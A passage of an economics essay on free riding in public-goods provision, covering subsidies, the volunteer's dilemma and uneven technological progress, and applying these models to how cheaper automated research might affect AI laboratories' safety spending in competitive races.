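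### Why a subsidy works differently

A government or a donor can also make a public good cheaper for contributors by paying part of the cost. Tax deductions for charitable gifts and offers to match donations both do this. A contributor who pays 10 cents for a dollar's worth of research may not care whether a subsidy or a new technology is responsible. But the optimal amount of research depends on its total cost, which a subsidy doesn't change.

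Without income effects, if the subsidy covers a share 1 − 1/n of the unit cost, each contributor faces a price of p/n, and voluntary supply is D(p/n), which is the optimum. Vassilakis finds the same rate for his model, in which a flat tax on every consumer finances the subsidy. For ten people the rate is 90%. It depends only on the number of contributors, not on how much they value the good, but this holds only if they are identical.

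The ten Cobb–Douglas actors show the difference between the two kinds of price cut:

| Case | Price to contributors | True unit cost | Supply | Samuelson optimum | Provision ratio | Private consumption of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 11 | 100 | 11% | 98.9 |
| 90% subsidy | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 90 |
| Tenfold fall in cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 110 | 1,000 | 11% | 98.9 |

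With the subsidy, each actor pays 9 in tax and contributes 1 voluntarily, and the provision ratio reaches 100%. The fall in cost leaves the ratio at 11%, but the actors would be better off with it than with the subsidy because it gives them more of the public good and more private consumption. The ratio is therefore useful for judging how much a group could still gain by cooperating, but not for comparing the benefits of different changes.

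A study of matched donations shows how voluntary supply, the numerator of the provision ratio, responds to a lower price. It doesn't measure the denominator, the optimal supply, unless the match is very generous. For example, ten identical beneficiaries with no income effects would buy the optimal amount under a 90% subsidy.

Caring about other people has an effect similar to a subsidy. Suppose each of ten actors values a benefit to any other actor at 0.1 times the same benefit to themselves. Each then acts as if the benefit were 1.9 times as large or, equivalently, as if the price were p/1.9. With a constant price elasticity of 1, the provision ratio rises from 10% to 19%. Tilman and colleagues studied the case where people care more about their own group than about outsiders. They find that even modest concern closes much of the welfare gap when private spending is a poor substitute for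 the public good, but closes much less of it when private spending is a good substitute.

A more demanding attitude would close the gap completely. Lamprecht (2025), in *Group Size, Kant-Nash Interaction, and Public Goods*, studies communities in which some members are "Kantian" and choose the gift they would like everyone to make, while the rest choose their gifts out of ordinary self-interest. If all *n* members were Kantian, each would reason that giving one unit came with n − 1 more from the others, so the hypothetical price of a unit would be p/n. In a mixed community, an extra self-interested member lowers that hypothetical price without giving as the Kantian rule requires. The Kantians may then end up worse off, even if the newcomer contributes something.

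### Published measures of free riding

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, proposed the provision ratio, equilibrium supply divided by optimal supply, as an "index of easy riding". They preferred "easy" to "free" because most people contribute something, but less than they should. Their index runs from 0 to 1, and they warned against reading it as a measure of welfare. Gaube reports that theorists and experimenters usually use the same two quantities, but he divides optimal supply by equilibrium supply, so a larger number means a larger shortfall.

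Economists have mostly used these measures to study group size rather than unit cost. Without income effects, the optimum is D(p/n), so a tenfold increase in beneficiaries raises it exactly as much as a tenfold fall in cost. Cornes and Sandler show that voluntary supply in this case is the same for a group of any size, so the ratio of voluntary supply to the optimum falls as the group grows. A fall in cost, however, raises both voluntary supply and the optimum.

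Gaube extends the result about larger groups to people who differ in income and taste. He assumes that people want more of both private consumption and the public good as they get richer, and that they don't spend less on the public good when it gets cheaper. Under these assumptions, the gap between voluntary and optimal supply always widens as the group grows. Newcomers affect voluntary supply only if they contribute, and their contributions act like extra income for the others. Newcomers also raise the optimal supply by lowering each person's share of the cost, and this effect is stronger.

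For actors with a constant elasticity of substitution s, Gaube's condition on spending holds if s is at least 1. An s above 1 also makes the ratio rise when production gets cheaper. The same preferences can therefore make the shortfall worse as the group grows and smaller as the cost falls. Gaube found no example in which his result failed, and these preferences don't produce one, because the ratio falls as *n* rises for every positive s.

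Cornes and Sandler also point out that the extent of easy riding depends on an unusually fine detail of people's preferences. Economists normally need to know how fast a good's marginal benefit falls, but to compare equilibrium with optimum, they need to know how that rate changes as supply grows. Comparing elasticities at p and p/n requires the same kind of information, so two demand curves that look alike near today's price may still imply opposite conclusions about cheaper production.

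The only case they single out as especially important is satiation, where people eventually want no more of the good. In their diagrams, equilibrium and optimum then converge as the group grows. They expect this of any good that people can have enough of. Their model differs from the example with a marginal benefit of 10 − Q because each purchase also brings its buyer a private benefit, which keeps people buying as others join. But the convergence happens for a similar reason: the optimum stops moving away while contributors keep buying.

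Private benefits can also reverse the usual response to other people's gifts. Cornes and Sandler show that actors may give more when others do if the private and public benefits are complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. Their example is NATO, where nuclear deterrence protected every ally and smaller members could rely on the large ones. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which the article dates to 1973, the allies planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first, so each needed its own army to make the shared deterrent useful. The article reports that data on nine allies' spending strongly supported the predicted change in how they responded to one another. If a public good has this feature, a fall in its cost leads to increases in contributions that reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling out.

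All these results concern how much of one good people supply. Cornes and Schweinberger (1996), in *Free Riding and the Inefficiency of the Private Production of Pure Public Goods*, allow for any number of public goods, private goods and inputs. They relate the efficiency loss to the number of households and to how many contribute nothing to one or more of the public goods. An earlier version of the paper attributed this non-contribution to differences between households. They also show that moving inputs from one public good to another can bring significant gains, even if the total inputs devoted to public goods stay the same. A fall in cost could therefore leave a group with the wrong mix of public goods as well as too small a total.

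The constant-elasticity case can also include actors who value the good differently. Without income effects, only the actor who values it most will pay for it, and the provision ratio is that actor's share of the total benefit, raised to the power e. If e is 1 and one of ten actors receives half of the total benefit, the group supplies 50% of the optimum, compared with 10% when all ten benefit equally. This percentage is higher when one actor has a large stake, but it still doesn't change as production gets cheaper.

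### Projects that one actor can pay for

We have assumed so far that contributors can buy any amount of the public good. Some public goods come only as whole projects, and the argument that cheap production ends free riding is most persuasive for these. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson generally expected large groups to fall further short of the optimum than small ones. He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, where at least one member benefits enough to justify paying the full cost alone.

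A fall in cost can make a group privileged, as it did for Bob and Sally when the cost of their radio station fell by 90%.

Cheaper production can get a given project funded without raising the share of worthwhile projects that are funded. Suppose 1,000/V possible projects are worth more than V in total to a group of ten actors, who share each project's benefit equally. If each project costs 10, 100 projects are worth carrying out, but only 10 are worth enough to a single actor for someone to pay. If the cost falls to 1, someone will pay for all of the original 100, but 1,000 are now worth carrying out, so the funded share is still 10%.

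If the original 100 projects were the only ones, the group would now have everything it could use. The number of projects that one actor would pay for at each cost gives a demand curve, so the earlier formula applies. The hopeful view is right for any fixed list of projects, but the pessimistic view is right if cheaper production keeps adding worthwhile projects at the same proportional rate.

In both cases, the total benefit depends on the sum of contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) drew attention to best-shot and weakest-link goods, which work differently. With a best-shot good, one actor should do all the work, because a second contributor would only duplicate it. That actor should contribute until the group's marginal benefit equals the unit cost, but a self-interested actor stops at D(p), so the provision ratio is again D(p)/D(p/n).

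With a weakest-link good, raising the smallest contribution by one unit requires all *n* identical actors to pay p, and all *n* benefit, so the optimal contribution from each is D(p). They can reach this optimum voluntarily at any price if each trusts the others to contribute that much. They can also get stuck at any lower level, because nobody gains by contributing more than the rest. Cheaper production raises the optimum but doesn't ensure that they reach it. Liu and Sandler (2024), in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation*, compare a wide range of rules for combining contributions and conclude that even the effect of group size on supply depends on the rule.

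### Waiting for someone else to act

If several actors would each pay for a project alone, each would still rather let another do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this. Each of *n* actors receives a benefit *v* if at least one of them pays a cost *c*, which is less than *v*. They decide at the same time, and everyone who volunteers pays, even if one volunteer would have been enough.

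The game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one actor pays. To reach one of them, however, the actors must somehow agree who that will be. Without such an agreement, identical actors may all behave in the same way, each volunteering with some probability. Let q be the probability that an actor does *not* volunteer. An actor who volunteers receives v − c for certain. One who doesn't receives v unless all n − 1 others also hold back, which happens with probability q to the power n − 1. For an actor to be indifferent between the two,

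v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/v

Nobody acts with probability qⁿ, which is c/v to the power n/(n − 1). For ten actors this gives:

| Cost as a share of one actor's benefit (c/v) | Chance that a given actor volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Average number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 89% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 28% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 0.005 | 44% | 0.3% | 4.4 |

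A tenfold fall in cost, from half of one actor's benefit (c/v = 0.5) to a twentieth (c/v = 0.05), cuts the chance of failure from 46% to 4%. As the cost falls further, the project becomes almost certain to happen, and the remaining problem is duplication. At a c/v of 0.05, nearly three actors pay on average when one would do, but this waste is tolerable because each payment is small. Each actor's expected payoff in this equilibrium is v − c, the same as from volunteering for certain. If exactly one actor paid, the average payoff would be v − c/n. The difference between these payoffs shrinks in proportion to the cost.

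In this model, the chance that nobody acts rises with group size, but only up to a limit. At a c/v of 0.5, that chance is 25% in a group of two, 46% in a group of ten and about 50% in a very large group. At a c/v of 0.05, it never exceeds 5% for any group size. A single actor would be certain to act at either ratio.

Large groups do better in some later models than in the earlier ones. Battaglini and Palfrey's *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* assumes that people differ and don't know one another's preferences. The chance of success may then rise or fall with group size, but average welfare always increases, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who can act at very little cost. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), volunteers share a cost that shrinks exponentially as more of them come forward. If volunteering is cheap enough, a larger group may be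 more likely to produce the good. But Nöldeke and Peña's *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (2020) finds that when a project needs several contributors, the probability of success still falls as the group grows, even in the best of the equilibria where everyone behaves alike.

People volunteer more than the basic model predicts. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), Diekmann tested the model on students in Mannheim, with real money at stake. When the cost of volunteering was half the benefit, the model predicted that 50% of players in groups of two would not volunteer, and 39% did not. For groups of five, the prediction was 84% and the result was 72%. If five people each decline to volunteer 72% of the time, independently, nobody volunteers in 19% of groups, less than half the predicted 42%.

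*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found a more serious departure from the theory. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but groups with no volunteer became rarer instead of more common. Some randomness in people's choices can explain this, because a few unpredictable people in a large group are enough to provide the good.

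Some people also want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave all but one member of a group a $10 bonus. If anybody volunteered to give up a small sum, the member without a bonus would receive most of the $10. Subjects could volunteer at once, wait until the last moment or refuse. When helping was anonymous and cost $4, an estimated 15% of subjects preferred to be the one who helped, and 40% wouldn't help even if nobody else could. When it cost $1, the estimates were 22% and 21%. When the experimenters announced the helpers' names at the end, the same reduction in cost raised the share who preferred to be the one who helped from 19% to 36%.

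Lowering the cost of helping thus increased the number of people who would help regardless of what others did. The calculations above leave out this motive. The researchers think a minority of such people is enough to overcome free riding when one volunteer can do the job, but not when a public good needs widespread participation.

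## Theory: what happens when only some contributors' costs fall

A new technology often reaches one contributor before the rest. If production costs fall for only one of the three actors in the example, the supply of the public good rises, but that actor may end up worse off. Much of the work on this case comes from climate economics, where one country may find a cheaper way to cut emissions that harm everybody.

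### One contributor pulls ahead

Suppose one actor, the innovator, becomes 20% more productive at no expense, so each unit of money it contributes now buys 1.2 units of the public good. The other two actors still get one unit. If they kept giving 25 each, the innovator would raise supply from 75 to 85, and its own utility would rise from 5,625 to 6,021.

But the others respond by giving less. In the new equilibrium, each of them gives 20, while the innovator spends 33.3 and produces 40, so total supply is 80. The others' utility rises to 6,400, and the innovator's falls to 5,333.

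These figures come from formulas by Buchholz and Hattori (2021), in *A Paradox of Coalition Building in Public Good Provision*. Let t be the innovator's productivity, so that its unit cost is 1/t. As before, each contributor's marginal benefit, x/Q, equals their own unit cost, so the others consume Q privately, but the innovator consumes only Q/t. Combining this with the three budgets gives

Q = (100 + 100 + 100t)/4

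as long as everyone contributes. The others' utility is Q² and the innovator's is Q²/t.

| Innovator's productivity | Innovator's output | Gift of each other actor | Total supply | Provision ratio | Innovator's utility | Utility of each other actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 50% | 5,625 | 5,625 |
| 1.2 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 44% | 5,333 | 6,400 |
| 1.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 39% | 5,104 | 7,656 |
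| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.25 | 112.5 | 0 | 112.5 | 33% | 5,625 | 11,250 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 33% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The innovator does worse and worse until its productivity has doubled. At that point the others give nothing and cannot cut their gifts further, so each additional improvement helps the innovator. It gains overall only once its productivity is more than 2.25 times the original level. This threshold is higher in larger groups, but with equal incomes it stays below four times the original level.

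The provision ratio also falls, from 50% to a third, whereas an equal fall in everyone's costs would have left it unchanged. At the optimum, the innovator would produce everything and the others would help pay, giving a supply of 150t. The ratio falls because the other two actors still face the old price and eventually stop contributing, which leaves the innovator to pay from a single income.

The ratio drops only if the public good takes up a large part of the innovator's budget. Buchholz and Hattori also analyze a version without income effects, in which the benefit of the good grows with the square root of supply. In that version, the slightest cost advantage makes everyone else stop giving. The innovator then buys what any one actor would buy at the new price, so supply and the provision ratio are the same as if everyone's costs had fallen, but the innovator pays for all of it. In a group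 of three, the innovator gains if its productivity rises by more than two thirds.

According to *Advantageous Leadership in Public Good Provision* (Buchholz and Eichenseer, 2017), an innovator is more likely to end up worse off if it is poor relative to the other contributors. A poor contributor spends little on the public good, so it saves little when the good gets cheaper.

### Keeping an expensive technology

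An actor who foresees this may prefer not to innovate. Buchholz and Konrad (1994), in *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, studied countries that choose a technology for reducing emissions before they decide how much to reduce. A country may choose the technology with the higher unit cost even if the cheaper one is available at no extra expense. The higher cost credibly commits it to small reductions later, so other countries reduce their own emissions more.

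In the three-actor example, an actor could gain by becoming less productive. If its productivity fell from 1 to 0.8, it would cut its output from 25 to 10, and the others would raise their gifts from 25 to 30 each. Its utility would rise to 6,125, while theirs would fall to 4,900. At a productivity of two thirds, it would stop giving and reach a utility of 6,667, the same as it could get by making a binding promise to give nothing. Low productivity can therefore replace such a promise when others would not believe it.

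A country can also gain from choosing a costly technology if it later negotiates with the others. In a 1992 working paper, Buchholz and Konrad point out that this choice shifts the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. A country that would do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms.

Buchholz and Hattori add that a country may refuse a better technology because adopting it would end cooperation among the others. In their numerical example, a sixth country, with an income of 15, chooses its technology before five others, with an income of 10 each, decide whether to set their contributions jointly. If the sixth keeps its old technology, the five cooperate and each spends half its income on the public good, while the sixth gives nothing. If it adopts a much better technology, the five don't cooperate and leave it to pay alone.

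The sixth country therefore has no reason to accept a new technology, even for free, unless it is more than about 6.7 times as productive as the old one. If the five could not cooperate, the sixth would accept one just over 1.5 times as productive. For technologies between about 3.3 and 6.7 times as productive, the world ends up with less of the public good because the five can cooperate.

All these results require the other contributors to see which technology an actor has chosen and to believe that the choice will last. An innovator who secretly adopted the 20% improvement would get the utility of 6,021 for as long as the others kept giving 25.

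The order of moves also affects the result. Buchholz and Eichenseer show, for two countries, that a contributor who moves first never loses from a costless improvement, because it can produce the same amount as before for less money, and the follower then has no reason to change its contribution. In the three-actor example, however, a first mover would contribute nothing until its productivity had doubled, so a small improvement would not change supply.

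### Who gains and who loses

Ihori (1996), in *International Public Goods and Contribution Productivity Differentials*, concluded that a country with high productivity does not necessarily have high welfare. In the table, the innovator has the lowest utility of the three at every productivity above 1, even where it has gained from the improvement, because all three enjoy the same supply of the public good and the innovator has given up the most private consumption to provide it. *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy* (2016) builds on Olson's idea that the rich bear the burden of public goods for the poor and establishes a version based on differences in productivity.

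Ihori also found that subsidising another country's contributions may lead to a "strong paradoxical result". A subsidy can leave its recipient worse off. Suppose the three actors all have their original costs, and one pays 20% of another's unit cost. The recipient raises its gift from 25 to 46, and its utility falls from 5,625 to 4,986. The subsidising actor's utility rises to 6,233, and it spends less in total than before because it cuts its own gift.

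A plain transfer of money works better for the recipient. Under Kai Konrad and Kjell Erik Lommerud's "Rotten Spouse Theorem", even a selfish spouse will want to give money to a partner who is better at producing something the whole household enjoys. In *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, Ley extends the theorem to any number of contributors with constant but unequal unit costs. If one of the less productive actors pays 10 to the innovator, who is 20% more productive, supply rises from 80 to 80.5. The payer's utility rises from 6,400 to 6,480 and the innovator's from 5,333 to 5,400.

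Such payments may still not make innovation worthwhile. If both of the others pay the innovator until they no longer want to give anything directly, the innovator's utility reaches 5,579, just short of its original 5,625. Ley also shows that the theorem can fail when returns diminish, because the more productive contributor may lose its advantage as it produces more. In his counterexample, a transfer to that contributor leaves the payer worse off.

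How well private consumption can replace the public good also affects who gains. Hattori (2005), in *Is Technological Progress Pareto-Improving for a World with Global Public Goods?*, sorts harmful progress into three kinds, all of which can occur if the two goods are substitutable:

- "self-sacrificing" progress harms the innovator and benefits others
- "self-centered" progress benefits the innovator and harms others
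- "self-defeating" progress harms everyone

If the goods are close complements, any type of progress benefits every country.

The 20% improvement in the example is self-sacrificing. If the elasticity of substitution were constant and below one third, a small improvement would also benefit the innovator. The innovator would then use more of the saving for private consumption instead of shifting its spending towards the public good.

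Progress can harm others if it makes private goods cheaper instead of the public good. If s is 2 and one actor becomes 20% better at producing private goods, that actor gives up more private consumption for each unit of the public good it provides, so it contributes less. Supply of the public good falls from 75 to 71.4, and the other two actors are worse off. If s is 5 and all three actors improve in this way, supply falls to 41.5 and all three are worse off, even though they consume more private goods. This last result requires private goods to be an unusually close substitute for the public good.

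### Sharing the technology

Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer (2015), in *Technological Transfers in Global Climate Policy*, show that an innovator can benefit from giving its technology away, because others who can produce more cheaply will also contribute more. In their example with ten identical countries, a small costless improvement doesn't benefit a country that keeps it to itself, but it does if at least five others adopt it. If all nine others adopt it, the innovator benefits even when their productivity rises slightly less than half as much as its own.

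Buchholz and colleagues find that research into cheaper production can reduce the supply of a public good if the research is expensive and few others can use the result, since the innovator then has less money left for the good itself.

In the three-actor example, one adopter besides the innovator is enough:

| Actors using the better technology | Total supply | Utility of each user | Utility of each non-user |
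|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | – | 5,625 |
| 1 | 80 | 5,333 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 85 | 6,021 | 7,225 |
| 3 | 90 | 6,750 | – |

All three do better if everyone uses the technology than if nobody does. But each gets more by not using it, whatever the others do, so free riding now occurs in the choice of technology rather than in the contribution. For instance, if the other two use it, the third gets 6,750 by using it too and 7,225 by refusing.

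Buchholz and colleagues recognise this problem, since in their model too the countries that keep the old technology gain most. They suggest several ways around it. Firms in the innovating countries may dominate the market for energy equipment, so their standards spread automatically. Adopters may also get local benefits, such as cleaner air, or the innovators could offer them financial aid. Countries that fear their refusal would discourage the innovator could jointly commit to adopting.

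Elsayyad and Morath (2016) give a different reason for sharing technology: it can lead others to contribute earlier. In their 2013 working paper, *Technology Transfers for Climate Change*, two countries can each contribute now or later. Neither yet knows how much it values climate protection, but each can find out by waiting. A country that waits may also discover that the other values protection more and will pay for the rest. But delay allows irreversible damage, which makes later contributions more expensive.

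If that extra expense is small, both countries wait, and if it is large, both act early. If it is in between, one may act early while the other waits. Sharing a cheaper technology can lead the second country to contribute sooner, so the country that shared it spends less. Elsayyad and Morath stress that this motive is selfish. They identify two scenarios in which sharing benefits the country that shares, but do not claim that it always does.

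Competition between producers weakens the case for sharing technology. Glachant, Ing and Nicolai (2016), in *The incentives to North-South transfer of climate-mitigation technologies*, suggest that the transfer of climate technology to developing countries has made little progress partly because the technology could become a vital asset in global markets. A country that shares it may get more climate protection but may also face stronger competitors.

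### A laboratory with cheaper research

None of these models describes AI laboratories, so applying them to a laboratory with better research automation than its rivals is an inference. Some of their assumptions fit well, because there are only a few leading laboratories and they can all use published safety research. If one laboratory begins to publish much more of it, the others may decide they need to do less.

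How much rivals cut back depends on what they were doing before. Those who publish little safety research have little to cut, and rivals will continue work on their own products because other laboratories' results do not replace it. The version without income effects is probably more realistic than the main example, since safety research is a small part of a large laboratory's budget. But its prediction that everyone else stops is too strong for laboratories that value different results or gain privately from doing the research.

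A laboratory seems unlikely to keep an expensive technology deliberately, because it has many uses for research automation besides safety work and will probably develop it anyway. It could decline to use the automation for safety work, but rivals would have little reason to rely on that decision because the laboratory could reverse it at any time. If automation made research several times cheaper, the cost reduction would also probably be large enough for the laboratory to gain despite its rivals' response.

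The argument about timing may not apply to AI safety research. Elsayyad and Morath assume that later contributions are more expensive, but if automation keeps improving, later safety research could be cheaper. Laboratories would then have a further reason to wait, unless the harm done in the meantime outweighed the saving. Sharing an automated safety researcher might persuade rivals to start sooner, and unlike countries in the climate models, rivals would have their own reasons to adopt it. Their interest in adopting it is also the main obstacle to sharing, because a system that can automate safety research can probably help them with capability research too.

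## Models in which the cheaper input also builds capabilities

In the calculations so far, only the cost of the public good changed. For an AI developer, automation also changes the price of the main alternative to safety research, which is making its next model more capable. Each hour a system spends on safety research could have gone to that work instead.

### What safety costs in forgone capability

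Suppose a year of research costs a developer $1 million, whether it goes into safety or capabilities. If automation cuts both costs to $100,000, the developer is in effect richer, because the same budget buys ten times as much research. But the relative price of safety hasn't fallen, because the developer still gives up a year of capability research for each year of safety research it funds.

The earlier formulas for the provision ratio still apply if "private consumption" means capability research. The table covers ten developers, and s is again the elasticity of substitution. In the last row, the marginal benefit of safety research is 10 − Q, measured in capability research, and producing a unit of safety research initially means giving up 5 units of capability research.

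| How developers value safety research | Ratio at the start | After a tenfold fall in the cost of safety research only | After a tenfold fall in both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 32.4% | 31.9% (supply × 3.2) | 32.4% (supply × 10) |
| s = 1 | 11% | 11% (supply × 10) | 11% (supply × 10) |
| s = 2 | 2.1% | 10.9% (supply × 91) | 2.1% (supply × 10) |
| Benefits run out, no income effects | 53% | 95% (supply × 1.9) | 53% (supply unchanged) |

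With a constant s, a tenfold fall in both costs has the same effect as a tenfold increase in every developer's budget. Developers divide the larger budget in the same proportions as before, as would a planner seeking the optimum, so the ratio does not change.

The last row was the most hopeful case when only the public good got cheaper. When both kinds of research get cheaper, developers in that row buy no more safety research than before and put the whole gain into capabilities. This assumes that each additional unit of capability research is as valuable as the last. If additional units became less valuable, developers would give up less by working on safety, and the gap could close.

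The two costs may also fall at different rates. If the cost of safety research halves while that of capability research falls by three quarters, the price of safety research relative to capability research doubles. In the last row's model, a rise in this relative price from 4 to 8 cuts the supply of safety research from 6 to 2 and the ratio from 62.5% to 22%, even though safety research costs fewer dollars than before.

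None of this applies to a charity or government that funds safety research but no capability research. It gets the full price cut, unless developers' demand for the same computing power pushes the price back up.

Developers might also give more to safety once they can easily afford the capability research they need to stay in business. For example, three developers might each have a budget of 100 and need 60 units of capability research. Each has utility (x − 60)·Q, where x is its own capability research and Q is the total supply of safety. If a unit of either costs 1, each developer provides 10 units of safety. When both costs halve, each provides 35, so the total rises from 30 to 105, while the provision ratio stays at 50%. However, the amount of capability research a developer needs probably depends on its rivals, who can also afford more. If the requirement doubles to 120 when costs halve,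 each provides only 20 units of safety.

### A race with a shared disaster

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this competition into a model. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Let K be the compute it spends on performance and L the compute it spends on safety. Two production functions turn these inputs into performance, P, and safety, S:

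P = B·Kᵝ

S = A·Lᵅ / Pᶿ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β give the percentage gain in safety or performance from 1% more compute. A 1% increase in performance reduces safety by θ%, so θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

Developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance. S gives the odds that a developer does *not* cause a disaster, so an S of 9 means a 90% chance. In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster. If one does, nobody receives the prize and every developer pays a cost, d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

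(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − spending on compute

Safety is a public good here because preventing a disaster protects every developer's prospects, but each developer counts only its own. With two identical developers and d = 1, each counts half the benefit its safety work brings to the pair.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. To see why, substitute the first production function into the second:

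S = (A/Bᶿ)·Lᵅ / K^(θβ)

One percent more safety compute raises S by α%, and one percent more performance compute lowers it by θβ%. If a developer increases both by the same percentage, safety improves only if α is greater than θβ. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies S by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ), which is 1.19 if θ is 0.5 and 0.84 if θ is 1.5. If the developer's chance of not causing a disaster was 90%, it would rise to 91.5% in the first case and fall to 88% in the second.

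But developers don't keep the division of compute fixed. As their systems get safer, they gain less from further safety work and a prize is more likely to exist, so they shift compute toward capabilities. With two developers, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1, halving the price of compute from 1 to 0.5 multiplies S by 1.12 if θ is 0.5 and by 0.93 if θ is 1.5. The shift in spending makes the change in S smaller but doesn't reverse it.

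In the case where safety falls, each developer buys 2.1 times as much safety compute as before and 1.8 times as much performance compute. Although safety research grows faster than capability research, a disaster becomes more likely because more capable systems need more safety research than the developers add. Measuring only the amount of safety research would therefore wrongly suggest that safety had improved.

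Automation could raise the productivity terms, A and B, instead of lowering the price of compute. If it doubles both, the same inputs produce 2^(1 − θ) times as much safety, so safety rises if θ is below 1 and falls if θ is above 1. If automation improves only safety research, only A rises, and the same inputs always produce more safety.

The result therefore depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate. They think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they cite a 2022 experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as model size increased. That experiment is weak evidence about systems that can automate research.

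### Helping one developer

In the same model, the result is different if compute gets cheaper for only one developer. A small subsidy to one of two identical developers can reduce safety, for the reasons above. But as the favoured developer's price falls towards zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. The rival can then barely compete, so the favoured developer no longer needs to focus on performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

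This prediction is more optimistic than the one about an innovator whose rivals cut their gifts, but it requires an overwhelming advantage and a prize of fixed size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not strictly hold if a developer values better performance for its own sake, because even a developer without rivals would then keep building capabilities.

The choice of recipient matters for more modest subsidies, such as one that halves a single developer's compute price. In the model, if the trade-off between safety and performance is fairly strong, it is safer to subsidise the developer that is already better at producing performance, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it. If the trade-off is very strong, it is safer to subsidise nobody.

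Helping the more careful developer often reduces safety when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, because the rival falls behind and puts less effort into safety to catch up. The policy works more reliably if the two disagree greatly about how hard safety is to achieve and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

These findings come from numerical solutions, not proofs. A program recalculates each developer's best reply to the others until their choices stop changing, and the researchers checked each claim at a finite set of parameter values. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race. This restriction matters most for the large subsidy, because an outmatched rival might quit. The model also assumes that performance and safety follow power laws in compute. Much evidence supports this assumption for performance, but the evidence for safety comes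 from only a few benchmarks.

### How many developers race

In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether cheaper inputs make developers safer depends on the technology. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that it can also depend on the number of competitors. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Spending more of its scarce resources on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety.

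When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. If each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because those firms have room to pursue both speed and safety.

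When the number of firms exceeds the critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. Cheaper automated research increases every firm's effective resources, which in this model can improve safety in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a crowded one. The result is less useful because no one knows the critical number for the real industry.

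### What a regulator would choose

A developer's compute has a third use, serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies how to divide compute among all three uses during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the baseline, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. A regulator then chooses a new division to minimize that probability. The new division cannot reduce the value of the services customers receive during the period by more than 11.5%, or delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

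If the shares must stay constant and customers give up the compute, safety's share can rise to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%. If the shares can vary, the probability falls to 51%. The best schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Knowledge gained early reduces nearly all of the later danger. Customers also lose less, because the developer has less compute and weaker models at that stage.

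In this scenario, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the baseline shares. The best schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%.

Opportunity cost matters here too, but it depends on which use of compute is reduced. Taking compute from capability research delays capability milestones, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so each unit of compute moved reduces danger by 25% more, but it also postpones better services for customers. Gan calculates that capability research is the cheaper source if customers would receive less than about 64% of all compute once the takeoff period ended, and that customers are otherwise. With a much larger allowance for lost services, the regulator would slow capability research in either case.

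The model's assumptions about learning limit how much cheap inputs can help safety. The developer's compute doubles every six months, which speeds up capability research. But the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. If that share stays at 5%, safety research uses more and more compute without producing knowledge any faster.

Some safety research also advances capabilities, which makes it harder to plan. Gan considers a regulator that has to fix constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points if safety research does not advance capabilities, but by up to 5.9 points if it does and customers can immediately use all the compute that capability research frees at the end. Faster progress makes the plan less of a burden on customers than the regulator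 expected, so an informed regulator would have chosen more safety.

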